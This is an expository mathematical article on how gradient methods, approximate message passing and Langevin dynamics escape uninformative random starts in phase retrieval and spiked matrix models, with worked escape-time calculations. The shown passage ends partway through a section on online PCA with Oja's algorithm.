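# Random starts near uninformative critical points in high-dimensional estimation, and when gradient methods recover the signal

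## Why a random start carries almost no information about the signal

Many problems in statistics, signal processing and machine learning involve estimating an unknown vector of d numbers, the signal, from n noisy or incomplete observations, where d is large. The usual method is to choose a loss, a function that measures how badly a candidate vector fits the data, and lower it by gradient descent, which starts at some vector and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the starting point hardly matters. In many estimation problems the loss is not convex, and the starting point can determine whether the method reaches the signal.

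Practitioners usually start gradient methods from a random vector. In high dimensions, this vector is nearly perpendicular to the signal, and the loss, averaged over all possible data, is often flat there. Gradient methods still frequently find the signal, but for years much of the exact theory assumed that the starting vector already had a fixed positive correlation with the signal, which a random vector lacks.

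### Two problems with one hidden direction

In a single-index model, each observation consists of a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and a response

y = σ(x·θ*),

sometimes with added noise. Here θ* is the signal, a vector of length one, and σ is a known function of one variable, the link function. The response depends on x only through its component along θ*. The main instance is phase retrieval, where σ(z) = z². The observer learns the size of each projection x·θ* but not its sign, much as a light detector records the intensity of a wave and loses its phase. Since θ* and −θ* produce the same data, no method can recover more than the signal up to its sign.

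The spiked matrix, or spiked Wigner model, looks quite different. The observer has a single symmetric d × d matrix

M = λ θ*θ*ᵀ + W,

the sum of a rank-one "spike" of strength λ and a noise matrix W, whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal). A typical entry of the spike has size λ/d, against 1/√d for the noise. At d = 10,000 and λ near one, the noise in each entry is about a hundred times larger than the signal, so only the combined effect of all the entries can reveal θ*. A natural loss for a unit vector θ is −½ θᵀMθ, and the vector that minimizes it is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue.

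In both problems, we measure the progress of a unit vector θ by its overlap with the signal, m = θ·θ*, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Weak recovery means reaching an overlap that stays above some fixed positive constant as d grows. Strong recovery means that m tends to 1 (or to ±1 where the signal's sign cannot be recovered). Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, describe a "search" phase that ends at weak recovery and a "descent" phase that then leads to strong recovery.

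### The overlap of a random vector

A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the coordinate axes until θ* lies along the first one. The overlap m is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/d. A typical overlap therefore has size 1/√d. At d = 10,000 that is 0.01, which puts the random start at an angle of about 89.4 degrees to θ*.

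For large d, the overlap m is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation 1/√d, so at d = 10,000 about 95% of random starts have an overlap between −0.02 and 0.02. The probability that m exceeds a fixed value η is at most exp(−dη²/2), which is about 2 in 10²² for η = 0.1 at the same d. Even the best of a million random starts would have an overlap of only about 0.05.

If θ* and −θ* are the poles of the sphere, the vectors with m near zero form a band around its equator. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, put the boundary of this band at |m| of order 1/√d. A band of that width contains nearly all the surface area of a high-dimensional sphere.

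### Why the loss is flat at the equator

An overlap of 0.01 would do no harm if the loss sloped steadily towards the signal. Whether it does depends first on whether we mean the empirical loss or the population loss. The empirical loss is the average over the n observed samples, and is the only one an algorithm can compute. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution of the data. Hou, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence for Low-rank Matrix Recovery via Riemannian Gradient Descent*, write the empirical loss as the population loss plus a deviation, which is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Heuristically, the deviation shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and they treat the population loss as a good guide to the empirical loss once n exceeds d by a power of log d.

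For Gaussian data the population loss has a simple exact form. Take the correlation loss, 1 − σ(x·θ)y, with σ scaled so that σ(z)² has average one for a standard Gaussian z. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, derive its average from a property of Hermite polynomials. In normalized form the first few of these are

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

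The Hermite polynomials h_k are orthonormal under the Gaussian distribution, meaning the average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. We can write σ as a sum of terms c_k h_k, where c_k is the average of σ(z)h_k(z).

Now let a = x·θ and b = x·θ*. Both are standard Gaussian, and the correlation between them is m. The property needed is that the average of h_j(a)h_k(b) equals m^k if j = k and 0 otherwise. A short calculation proves it. The function exp(ua − u²/2) expands into the sum of u^k h_k(a)/√(k!), and likewise for b with a second variable v. The average of exp(ua − u²/2) exp(vb − v²/2) is exp(uvm), and matching the powers of u and v on the two sides gives the result. All the cross terms in the average of σ(a)σ(b) then drop out, which leaves

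L(m) = constant − c₁² m − c₂² m² − c₃² m³ − …

The loss depends on θ only through m. For phase retrieval, the scaled link is z²/√3, whose only nonzero coefficients satisfy c₀² = 1/3 and c₂² = 2/3, so L = (2/3)(1 − m²). At d = 10,000, the loss at a random start is about one part in ten thousand below its maximum. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the squared loss on the sphere has the same form, apart from a factor of two and a constant, so the choice of the correlation loss is not essential here.

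Moving θ changes L only by changing m, so the gradient along the sphere is the derivative dL/dm times the vector θ* − mθ. At m = 0, this derivative equals −c₁². If c₁ is nonzero, as for σ(z) = z, the loss decreases towards the signal even at the equator. If c₁ = 0, the gradient is zero everywhere on the equator, so every point there is an uninformative critical point. Phase retrieval has c₁ = 0 because z² is even and h₁ is odd.

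The first nonzero coefficient determines how fast the slope grows away from the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues call the lowest power k ≥ 1 of m that appears in the population loss its information exponent. Equivalently, the first k − 1 derivatives of the loss with respect to m vanish at m = 0 and the k-th does not. They also require the k-th derivative to be negative, so that the loss falls towards the signal. The links z and max(0, z) have exponent 1, z² and |z| have exponent 2, and z³ − 3z has exponent 3. Wei and colleagues give z² exp(−z²) as an example with exponent 4. A small change to the link can change the exponent substantially. The link z³ has exponent 1 because it contains a multiple of h₁, and subtracting 3z removes that part and raises the exponent to 3. The spiked matrix model has exponent 2, like phase retrieval, because W has mean zero and the average of −½ θᵀMθ is therefore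 −(λ/2)m².

The exponent depends on both the link and the loss, and transforming the responses y before fitting can sometimes lower it. Wei and colleagues use the established name "generative exponent" for the smallest value achievable this way.

### How long the population loss alone would take

The population loss gives a best-case estimate of the time needed to leave the equator. Keep only its leading term, rescaled to −m^k, and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The vector θ* − mθ has squared length 1 − m², so the overlap obeys dm/dt = k m^(k−1)(1 − m²). While m is small the last factor is close to one, and what remains is the reduced flow

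dm/dt = k m^(k−1), starting from m = 1/√d.

For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate and reaches order one after about one time unit, regardless of the dimension. For k = 2, the overlap is m(t) = e^(2t)/√d, which reaches one at t = (1/4) log d. For k ≥ 3, separating variables shows that the overlap reaches one at t = (d^((k−2)/2) − 1)/(k(k − 2)), which is about √d/3 for k = 3 and d/8 for k = 4.

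| Information exponent | Example of a link | Time to leave the equator | At d = 10,000 | At d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | z² | (1/4) log d | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | √d/3 | 33 | 333 |
| 4 | z² exp(−z²) | d/8 | 1,250 | 125,000 |

With exponent k = 2, every doubling of the overlap takes the same time, about 0.35 units. With exponent 3, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02 at d = 10,000, takes half of the total time, and with exponent 4 it takes three quarters. Restoring the factor 1 − m² affects only the end of the path, and for k = 2 the overlap then reaches 0.9 after 2.7 time units.

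These times measure how flat the loss is and do not account for the amount of data. Ben Arous and colleagues study the corresponding discrete recursion, in which each step adds a multiple of (s/d)m^(k−1) to the overlap. With a fixed step-size constant s, weak recovery takes on the order of d steps for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k/2) for k ≥ 3. They present this as the best case, since real samples add noise to the gradient at every step. One-pass SGD, which uses each sample once, needs on the order of d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors.

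So far m has started out positive, but half of all random starts have a negative overlap. When k is even, the right-hand side of the reduced flow has the same sign as m, so a negative overlap becomes more negative and the flow heads for −θ*, which is as good as θ* in phase retrieval and the spiked matrix. When k = 1, the constant push carries the estimate across the equator and on to the signal. When k = 3, a flow that starts with a negative overlap never reaches the signal. The right-hand side, 3m², is positive on both sides of the equator and zero on it, so a start at −1/√d follows m(t) = −1/(√d + 3t), which approaches the equator but never crosses it. At d = 10,000, a start at +0.01 reaches the signal in 33 time units, while a start at −0.01 gets only to −0.005 in that time.

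Only noise can then carry the estimate across the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues avoid the problem by stating their theorems for starts on the signal's side. They expect similar results for all starts if the noise in the signal's direction is spread out enough. Without such an assumption, they note, a start with m exactly zero can stay trapped forever.

### What the noise allows, and two standards of comparison

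For the spiked matrix, the population loss −(λ/2)m² has its minima at ±θ* for every positive λ. Yet no method can find the signal when λ is small, because the empirical loss is close to the population loss only at vectors chosen without regard to the data. At such a vector, the noise term θᵀWθ is of order 1/√d. But its maximum over the sphere is close to 2, and a method that lowers the empirical loss moves towards vectors where this term is large.

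The BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, gives the exact boundary. *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing* (Montanari and Venkataramanan, 2017) reviews the result. The noise alone produces a bulk of eigenvalues that fills the interval from −2 to 2. If λ is below 1, the largest eigenvalue of M stays at the edge of this bulk, and the overlap of its eigenvector with the signal tends to zero. If λ exceeds 1, this eigenvalue separates from the bulk and converges to λ + 1/λ, and the squared overlap converges to 1 − 1/λ². At λ = 2, the eigenvalue is 2.5 and the overlap is about 0.87. At λ = 1.1, the eigenvalue is 2.009, barely outside the bulk, and the overlap is about 0.42.

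Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026) note in *Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models* that when the signal is equally likely to point in any direction, even detecting the spike is impossible below λ = 1, however much computation is used. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) contains a proof of similar transitions for a much wider class of random matrices, with a threshold that depends on the eigenvalue distribution of the noise.

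A spectral start puts this transition to use. For the spiked matrix it is the top eigenvector of M. For a single-index model one first builds the matrix

(1/n) Σ T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where T is some function of the responses, and takes its top eigenvector. With z = x·θ*, the average of this matrix is a multiple of the identity plus θ*θ*ᵀ times the average of T(y)(z² − 1), so the problem is again one of finding a spike in noise. For phase retrieval the best choice is T(y) = (y − 1)/(√(2n/d) + y − 1), according to earlier work that Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, build on. This function never exceeds 1, so a few samples with very large responses cannot dominate the matrix. With it the spectral method achieves weak recovery as soon as n/d exceeds 1/2, and below 1/2 no method can achieve it for a Gaussian signal. The price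 is that the user must design T for the model at hand, which a random start avoids.

Approximate message passing (AMP) is the other standard. For the spiked matrix it starts from the idea of repeatedly multiplying the current estimate by M and applying a function f to every coordinate, chosen to remove some of the noise. Such an iteration is hard to analyse, because after one step the estimate already depends on W and the next multiplication brings in the same noise again. AMP subtracts a correction:

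xᵗ⁺¹ = M f(xᵗ) − b_t f(xᵗ⁻¹),

where b_t is the average derivative of f over the coordinates of xᵗ. The correction cancels the part of the new vector that the old noise would distort. As Montanari and Venkataramanan explain, each coordinate of xᵗ then behaves, for large d, like μ_t X + σ_t G, where X is a coordinate of the signal (scaled to unit variance), G is independent Gaussian noise, and the two numbers μ_t and σ_t follow an explicit recursion called state evolution:

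μ_{t+1} = λ E[X f(μ_t X + σ_t G)], σ²_{t+1} = E[f(μ_t X + σ_t G)²].

This recursion gives the exact performance of AMP. A conjecture from statistical physics is that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than AMP with the best choice of f. In phase retrieval with a Gaussian signal, the best version of AMP achieves weak recovery above n/d = 1/2 and strong recovery above about 1.13. Chen and colleagues describe the strong recovery threshold as the best currently known for AMP.

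The simplest case, f(x) = x, shows how state evolution works and also where it breaks down. Let r_t = μ_t²/σ_t² be the ratio of signal to noise in the estimate. The two equations combine into

r_{t+1} = λ² r_t/(1 + r_t).

For λ > 1, this recursion has a positive fixed point at r = λ² − 1. The squared overlap there is r/(1 + r) = 1 − 1/λ², the same as for the top eigenvector. But r = 0 is also a fixed point for every λ. It is unstable when λ > 1, so any positive ratio, however small, grows away from it.

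### Why a fixed number of steps predicts an overlap of zero

A random start has r of order 1/d, which tends to zero as d grows. Near zero, each step multiplies r by about λ², so after T steps r is roughly λ^(2T)/d. If T stays fixed while d grows, this vanishes, so the limiting theory predicts r = 0 at every step. If T can grow with d, r reaches order one after about log d/(2 log λ) steps. At d = 10,000, that is about 7 steps for λ = 2 and 48 for λ = 1.1. This extrapolates the recursion beyond the range in which the classical theorems justify it, but it shows that the order of the limits matters, since with λ = 2 a prediction of zero overlap could already be badly wrong after seven steps.

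The difficulty extends beyond AMP. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) describes a broad class of first-order algorithms, including gradient descent, much as state evolution describes AMP. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) proves that when n and d grow in proportion and the number of steps T is fixed, the joint distribution of the coordinates over those steps converges to that of a random process for a single coordinate. This process contains Gaussian noise and, in general, memory terms for the effect of earlier steps on later ones; in AMP, the correction removes these terms. The theorem assumes that the pairs of signal and start coordinates are drawn independently from one fixed joint distribution. If the start is random and independent of the signal, and the signal's coordinates have mean zero, the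 correlation in that distribution is exactly zero, and the actual overlap of 1/√d disappears in the limit.

Liang, Sen and Sur (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Langevin Dynamics in Spiked Matrix Models*, studied Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added random noise. They derived exact equations for the overlap over a fixed time span as d grows, and then let the time go to infinity. When λ is above the BBP threshold, the initial correlation is a positive constant and the added noise vanishes, the squared overlap tends to 1 − 1/λ², whatever the constant. If the initial correlation is zero, the overlap stays at zero. A true random start has an overlap of 1/√d, which is positive for every finite d but zero in the limit, so under the theorem its overlap stays at zero, even though at finite d it may behave more like a start with positive correlation. Liang and colleagues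 say that they assume a "warm start" and that their approach does not seem suited to random ones.

Gheissari and colleagues observe that zero correlation is always a fixed point of the limiting equations for the spiked matrix, so those equations can describe recovery only from a warm start. Han (2025) writes in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent* that, in phase retrieval, DMFT effectively treats a random start as the zero vector and so doesn't capture the dynamics of gradient descent. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that studies in statistical physics that use such limits have often chosen a small positive initial overlap and kept it fixed as d grows.

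Mondelli and Venkataramanan (2020), in *Approximate Message Passing with Spectral Initialization for Generalized Linear Models*, remark that the standard AMP analysis of phase retrieval needs a start that is correlated with the signal but independent of the measurements, and that such a start is typically not available. They use a spectral start instead, as Montanari and Venkataramanan had done for matrices. Since the spectral estimate depends on the same data as the later steps, the old proofs no longer apply, and both papers had to extend state evolution to cover it. This gives a complete procedure with exact guarantees, but it does not explain the random start that practitioners use.

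A warm start also removes most of the difficulty, at least for one-pass SGD. Ben Arous and colleagues ran it on phase retrieval at d = 3,000. Four runs from an overlap of 0.5 stayed close to the curve predicted from the population loss and converged quickly. Four runs from random starts used almost all their data near the equator and left it at visibly different times. They also prove that whenever the information exponent is at least 2, the share of the data needed for the descent phase tends to zero as d grows.

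Those runs scatter because the noise can strengthen the initial overlap, cancel it or reverse its sign. In the spiked matrix, the component of Mθ along the signal is λm + θ*ᵀWθ, and both terms are of order 1/√d at a random start. Chen and colleagues find the same balance in the first steps of AMP for phase retrieval, where the random perturbation is as large as the overlap. The reduced flow follows the average motion from m = 1/√d, so relying on it requires proof that the noise does not keep the overlap near zero and that the approximations remain accurate for a number of steps that grows with d. The open question is whether the dynamics at finite d escape from the equator, and how many steps and samples the escape takes.

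## A spiked matrix with all the data in hand: gradient flow and Langevin dynamics

For the spiked matrix M = λθ*θ*ᵀ + W, we can work out almost entirely by hand how a trajectory from a random start leaves the equator. The algorithm has access to the whole matrix throughout, and the loss −½ θᵀMθ is quadratic, so gradient flow has an explicit solution for any matrix and any start.

### Gradient flow is a continuous power iteration

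On the unit sphere, gradient flow on this loss obeys

dθ/dt = Mθ − (θᵀMθ)θ.

The second term only keeps the length of θ equal to one. We can therefore drop it, solve the linear equation du/dt = Mu, and rescale at the end, which gives

θ(t) = e^(tM) θ(0) / ‖e^(tM) θ(0)‖.

Power iteration, the textbook way to compute a top eigenvector, repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result. Gradient flow does the same with the matrix e^M, once per unit of time.

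Let e₁, e₂, … be the eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ > …, and let c_i be the component of the start along e_i. At time t, the component along e_i is proportional to c_i e^(ℓ_i t), so the component along e₁ grows relative to all the others. The noise W affects the flow only through the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M. The start's overlap c₁ with e₁ therefore matters, rather than its overlap with the signal. Since the start is independent of M, c₁ is also approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. The sign of c₁ determines whether the flow ends at e₁ or −e₁.

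The other eigenvectors are also critical points, but Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Rank-one matrix estimation*, point out that each is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The flow fails to converge to the top eigenvector only if c₁ is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

### How long the escape takes

Above the BBP threshold, ℓ₁ is close to λ + 1/λ and all the other eigenvalues are at most about 2. Suppose that everything except the top component grows at the fastest rate available to it, e^(2t). The top component starts at 1/√d and draws level when e^((λ + 1/λ − 2)t) = √d, that is, at

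t = log d / (2(λ + 1/λ − 2)).

At d = 10,000, the escape takes about 9 time units for λ = 2 and about 500 for λ = 1.1. The gap λ + 1/λ − 2 equals (λ − 1)²/λ, so near the threshold, halving λ − 1 makes the escape take about four times as long.

The formula is correct to leading order as d grows, but at realistic dimensions it is too pessimistic, because few eigenvalues lie close to 2. The exact solution by Bodin and Macris includes the contribution of the whole bulk. The squared length of this contribution grows as I₁(4t)/(2t), where I₁ is a modified Bessel function, and for large t it behaves like e^(4t)/t^(3/2) up to a constant. Setting it equal to the squared top component, e^(2(λ + 1/λ)t)/d, gives the last column below. The third column leaves out W, so the overlap grows at the rate λ, as it would on the population loss.

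| λ | d | Population loss alone | Leading-order formula | With the whole bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 4.2 | 507 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 760 | 197 |

At d = 10,000, the noise in the matrix thus doubles the escape time for λ = 2 and makes it more than twelve times as long for λ = 1.1. The second figure is only a typical value, because the top eigenvalue varies between matrices by an amount of order 1/√d, which at this dimension is comparable to the gap of 0.009.

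An unlucky start delays the escape relatively little. At λ = 2, an overlap with e₁ of only 0.1/√d adds at most log(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 time units, and about 92% of random starts have a larger overlap.

Bodin and Macris studied warm starts. From a large initial overlap with the signal, such as 0.5, the overlap can rise above its final value √(1 − 1/λ²) and then fall back, so they suggest that stopping early may improve the estimate. Gradient flow from a random start should not show this effect. By the time it has escaped, its overlap with the signal is essentially √(1 − 1/λ²) times its overlap with e₁, and the overlap with e₁ only increases.

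### Counting steps instead of time

On a computer, a linear method multiplies by M a whole number of times, and after D multiplications it has computed q(M)θ(0) for some polynomial q of degree D. Zhang (2026), in *Eigenvalue and Eigenvector Approximation for Random Matrices Using Low-Degree Polynomials*, shows that the number of multiplications needed to recover e₁ from a random Gaussian start has a sharp threshold at log d/(2 log λ). The overlap with e₁ tends to zero for every q if D is below this threshold by a fixed proportion, and tends to one for the best q if D is above it by a fixed proportion.

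AMP with f(x) = x reaches the same threshold, so Zhang confirms the number of steps suggested by extrapolating state evolution. The limit again overestimates the number of steps needed at finite dimension. At d = 10,000, the top component matches all the others after about 6 steps for λ = 2 and 30 for λ = 1.1, whereas the limit gives 7 and 48.

By the same calculation, plain power iteration takes about 11 and 140 steps. AMP is faster because it subtracts the previous vector at each step, which slows the growth of the bulk. Near the BBP threshold, AMP's step count grows like 1/(λ − 1), whereas the leading-order time for gradient flow grows like 1/(λ − 1)².

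### Langevin dynamics from the worst start and from a random one

Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient flow, with less noise when the inverse temperature β is larger. In the long run, the distribution of the estimate approaches the Gibbs distribution, whose density on the sphere is proportional to exp(½βd θᵀMθ). The mixing time is the time until these two distributions differ by at most 1/4 in the probability they give to any event.

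Gheissari and colleagues write β = r/λ and keep both r and λ fixed as d grows. The value r = 1 is critical. Below it, a Gibbs sample has vanishing overlap with e₁; above it, the squared overlap is close to 1 − 1/r. Their main theorem holds once λ exceeds a bound that depends on r:

- If r < 1, the mixing time is of order log d from every start, but the dynamics learns nothing about the signal.
- If r > 1, the mixing time from the worst start is exponential in d, while from a uniformly random start it is of order log d.

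In the second case, the dynamics escape from a random start, reach the full equilibrium correlation with the signal within order log d time, and then keep it. Gheissari and colleagues point out that earlier recovery guarantees for Langevin dynamics in this model required λ to grow as a power of d.

### How the proof works

The proof follows a single number, the overlap a = θ·e₁ with the top eigenvector. Apart from a correction of relative size 1/d, it obeys

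da = (ℓ₁ − h − 1/β) a dt + √(2(1 − a²)/(βd)) dB,

where h = θᵀMθ and B is a standard Brownian motion. The term −1/β represents the pull of the noise back towards the equator, where nearly all the area of the sphere lies. To have a definite case, take λ = 25 and r = 2, so that 1/β = 12.5 and ℓ₁ is about 25.04.

We first show that the drift near the equator points away from it, whatever the estimate's other coordinates are. Since h is at most ℓ₁a² + ℓ₂(1 − a²), the coefficient of a in the drift is at least (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(1 − a²) − 1/β. In our case, this bound is 10.5 at the equator and stays positive until |a| reaches 0.68.

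An outward drift proportional to a does nothing at a = 0, so the noise has to make the first move. The proof compares a, after a change of variable that makes the noise constant, with the process

dY = Y dt + dB/√d, starting from Y = 0.

This is a mean-repelling Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the drift pushes Y away from its mean. At time t, Y is Gaussian with variance (e^(2t) − 1)/(2d). The noise spreads Y to a size of order 1/√d within about one time unit, and the drift then makes it grow exponentially. Y reaches a fixed level R at about time log(R√d), and the probability that it takes s units longer is at most 2e^(−s). Since the rescaled overlap is always at least as large in absolute value as Y, it also reaches the level in order log d time, even from a start exactly on the equator. Its absolute value then stays above a slightly lower level for any polynomial length of time, except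 with exponentially small probability.

The proof must also show that the other d − 1 directions settle quickly. It uses the Bakry–Émery criterion, a condition on the curvature of the loss and of the sphere. Where this criterion holds, the relative entropy between the current distribution and the equilibrium one decays exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on d. Here it holds on the two caps where |a| exceeds 0.54. Because the estimate almost never leaves its cap, the proof can replace the loss outside with a steep wall without changing the outcome. The relative entropy is at most of order d after one unit of time, so reducing it to a small constant takes a further time of order log d.

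These steps fit together only if the drift carries the estimate into a cap, which means that the level where the guaranteed drift ends (0.68 here) must be higher than the one where the cap begins (0.54). The condition for this is

r > λ²(λ + 1)²/(λ − 1)⁴.

For r = 2, λ must exceed about 8.9, although a simpler sufficient condition in the paper requires λ > 25. For r = 1.1, λ must exceed about 63. A weak spike satisfies the condition only at low temperature. For example, λ = 2 requires r > 36. At β = λ, the Gibbs distribution is the posterior distribution of the signal given M, and r = λ², so the inequality reduces to λ > 3. When λ > 3, Langevin dynamics from a random start produces a posterior sample in time of order log d.

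The restriction on λ probably comes more from the method of proof than from the dynamics. The bound on h allows for an estimate on the equator that points entirely along the second eigenvector, which a typical estimate does not. When β is below 1, the equilibrium value of h on the equator is about β, which makes the growth rate λ + 1/λ − β − 1/β. This is positive whenever r exceeds 1, for every λ > 1. This heuristic argument suggests that escape in time of order log d extends well beyond the range of the theorem.

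### Why the sign is the only exponential obstacle

For r > 1, the Gibbs distribution puts half its mass near e₁ and half near −e₁, because θ and −θ have the same loss. Langevin dynamics started at e₁ quickly reaches equilibrium within its own hemisphere. To reach equilibrium on the whole sphere, it must become equally likely to be in either hemisphere, which requires crossing the equator against the drift.

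Gheissari and colleagues determine how long this takes. The logarithm of the worst-case mixing time, divided by d, converges for 1 < r ≤ λ to

Δ = r/2 − (r − 1)²/(4λ²) − ½ log r − ½.

For r = 2 and λ = 25, this is 1 − 0.0004 − 0.3466 − 0.5, or about 0.153 per dimension. The mixing time is then roughly e^(0.153d), about 10⁶⁶ at d = 1,000. A Gibbs sample lies near the equator with probability about e^(−Δd). The dynamics mixes within a half in time of order log d, so we can regard each such period as a new attempt to reach the equator, which takes about e^(Δd) attempts.

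The proof of this rate also shows that only crossing between the two halves takes exponential time. From any start, after order log d time, the distribution is close to a mixture with weight p on the equilibrium of one half and 1 − p on that of the other. At full equilibrium, p = ½. A uniformly random start already has this value by symmetry, so it needs no crossing, while a start at a pole has p equal to 0 or 1.

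A particular random start need not have p = ½. In our example, the linearized equation for a has a growth rate of about 12.5. Under this approximation, a start at a = +1/√d ends near e₁ about 84% of the time and near −e₁ otherwise, because the injected noise is about as large as the initial overlap. This does not harm estimation, since both halves give equally good estimates. The worst-case mixing time is therefore a poor guide to how fast Langevin dynamics finds the signal.

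### What the fixed-time equations had left open

Liang and colleagues had already calculated where Langevin dynamics ends up after a warm start. Their version penalizes the length of θ instead of fixing it. Translated to the sphere, the squared overlap with the signal tends to

(1 − 1/r)(1 − 1/λ²)

for r > 1. The first factor is the loss due to temperature and the second is the error of the top eigenvector itself. For r < 1 the injected noise erases even a warm start. The formula agrees with the equilibrium that Gheissari and colleagues describe, and for r = 2 and λ = 25 it gives an overlap of 0.71. What the fixed-time equations could not show was how a random start gets there.

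The escape takes about log d divided by twice the growth rate, which exceeds any fixed time span once d is large enough, but the d required can be very large. At a growth rate of 12.5, the overlap grows by a factor of about 270,000 in one time unit. By this estimate, a typical random start escapes within one unit for every d up to about 7 × 10¹⁰, whereas the limiting equations predict an overlap of zero at that time.

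### When the noise comes from the data

In Langevin dynamics the algorithm supplies the noise that moves the overlap off zero. AMP adds no noise of its own, but the matrix W can play the same part. Li, Fan and Wei (2023), in *Approximate message passing from random initialization with applications to ℤ₂ synchronization*, were the first to prove this. ℤ₂ synchronization is the spiked matrix problem in which every coordinate of the signal is either 1/√d or −1/√d. Their version of AMP uses this knowledge by applying the function tanh to each coordinate, which pushes large values towards two opposite levels. Near the equator tanh is almost linear, and the overlap m_t at step t follows

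m_{t+1} ≈ λ(m_t + g_t),

where the g_t are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d. They are independent because the correction term in AMP removes the effect of noise that earlier steps have already used.

The proof must rule out a long run of early steps in which g_t cancels m_t. Li and colleagues divide the steps into blocks of length proportional to log d/(λ − 1). Over one block, the accumulated noise is a Gaussian variable with a large variance, and it is independent of the overlap at the start of the block. Adding a fixed number to a centred Gaussian variable cannot raise the probability that the result falls in a given interval centred at zero. Each block therefore has only a small chance of leaving the overlap below √(λ − 1)/d^(1/4), whatever happened in earlier blocks, and the probability that the overlap stays below this level for 200 blocks in a row is less than a constant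 times d^(−11). Chen and colleagues later adapted this argument to AMP for phase retrieval.

The recursion also shows that the initial overlap can contribute less than the noise. When later growth is divided out so that the two can be compared, the noise adds up to a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1/√(d(λ² − 1)). At λ = 1.1, this is about 2.2/√d, more than twice the typical initial overlap.

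Once the overlap exceeds √(λ − 1)/d^(1/4), the signal dominates the noise, and the overlap grows by a factor of at least about √(1 + (λ − 1)/3) per step. When it reaches order √(λ² − 1), ordinary state evolution becomes accurate, and the estimate then reaches the lowest error that any method can achieve asymptotically. The whole escape takes order log d/(λ − 1) steps.

The theorem covers λ up to 1.2, a limit Li and colleagues impose only to simplify the presentation. It also requires λ − 1 to be at least of order d^(−1/9) log d. If we set the unspecified constant to one, d must reach about 10²¹ before any λ up to 1.2 satisfies this condition. Their simulations show the same behaviour at far smaller dimensions. They used d = 10,000 and 20 random matrices for each of λ = 1.15 and 1.2. Within several tens of steps, AMP from a random start came close to the accuracy of AMP from a spectral start.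 Power iteration takes about as many steps to compute the spectral start.

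## A spiked covariance seen one sample at a time: the price of a random start in online PCA

In the spiked matrix problem, the algorithm had the whole matrix at every step. Many applications supply the data as a stream instead, and an algorithm may see each sample only once. The standard model for this case is the spiked covariance, in which every sample x is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance

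I + λ²θ*θ*ᵀ.

Its variance is 1 + λ² along the signal and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates θ* by the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, which is the average of xxᵀ over all n samples. At d = 10,000, this matrix has 100 million entries. Oja's algorithm, perhaps the most popular method for online PCA, stores only the current estimate θ. For each new sample it computes

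θ + (s/d)(x·θ)x

and rescales the result to length one. This is a step of one-pass SGD on the loss −½(x·θ)², whose average is −½(1 + λ²m²). The information exponent is therefore 2, and every point on the equator is an uninformative critical point.

For exponent 2, the general theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues gives a sample size of order d log d, up to a further logarithmic factor, but does not give the constants. In *The Phase Transition in Online PCA*, Dey (2026) finds the exact constant for Oja's algorithm from a uniformly random start.

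### What one sample does to the overlap

We write the current estimate as θ = mθ* + √(1 − m²) e, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to the signal. The new sample x matters mainly through two independent Gaussian variables, a = x·θ* with variance 1 + λ² and c = x·e with variance 1. Then b = x·θ = ma + √(1 − m²) c.

Before rescaling, the step changes the overlap from m to m + (s/d)ab. It also changes the squared length of the estimate from 1 to

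1 + (2s/d)b² + (s²/d²)b²‖x‖².

Since ‖x‖² is close to d, the last term is about (s²/d)b², so the rescaling divides the overlap by roughly 1 + (s + s²/2)b²/d. The average of ab is (1 + λ²)m and the average of b² is 1 + λ²m². Multiplying out and keeping terms of order 1/d gives

m_{k+1} = m_k + (αm_k − βm_k³)/d + (noise)/d,

with α = s(λ² − s/2) and β = sλ²(1 + s/2). Near the equator, the noise term is approximately s·a·c, which has mean zero and standard deviation s√(1 + λ²).

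The negative part of α comes from the rescaling. Each step adds a vector of squared length about s²b²/d that is nearly perpendicular to both the signal and the current estimate. Shrinking the result back to length one also shrinks the overlap. This loss grows with the square of s, while the gain from the signal grows only in proportion to s, so a large enough step makes α negative.

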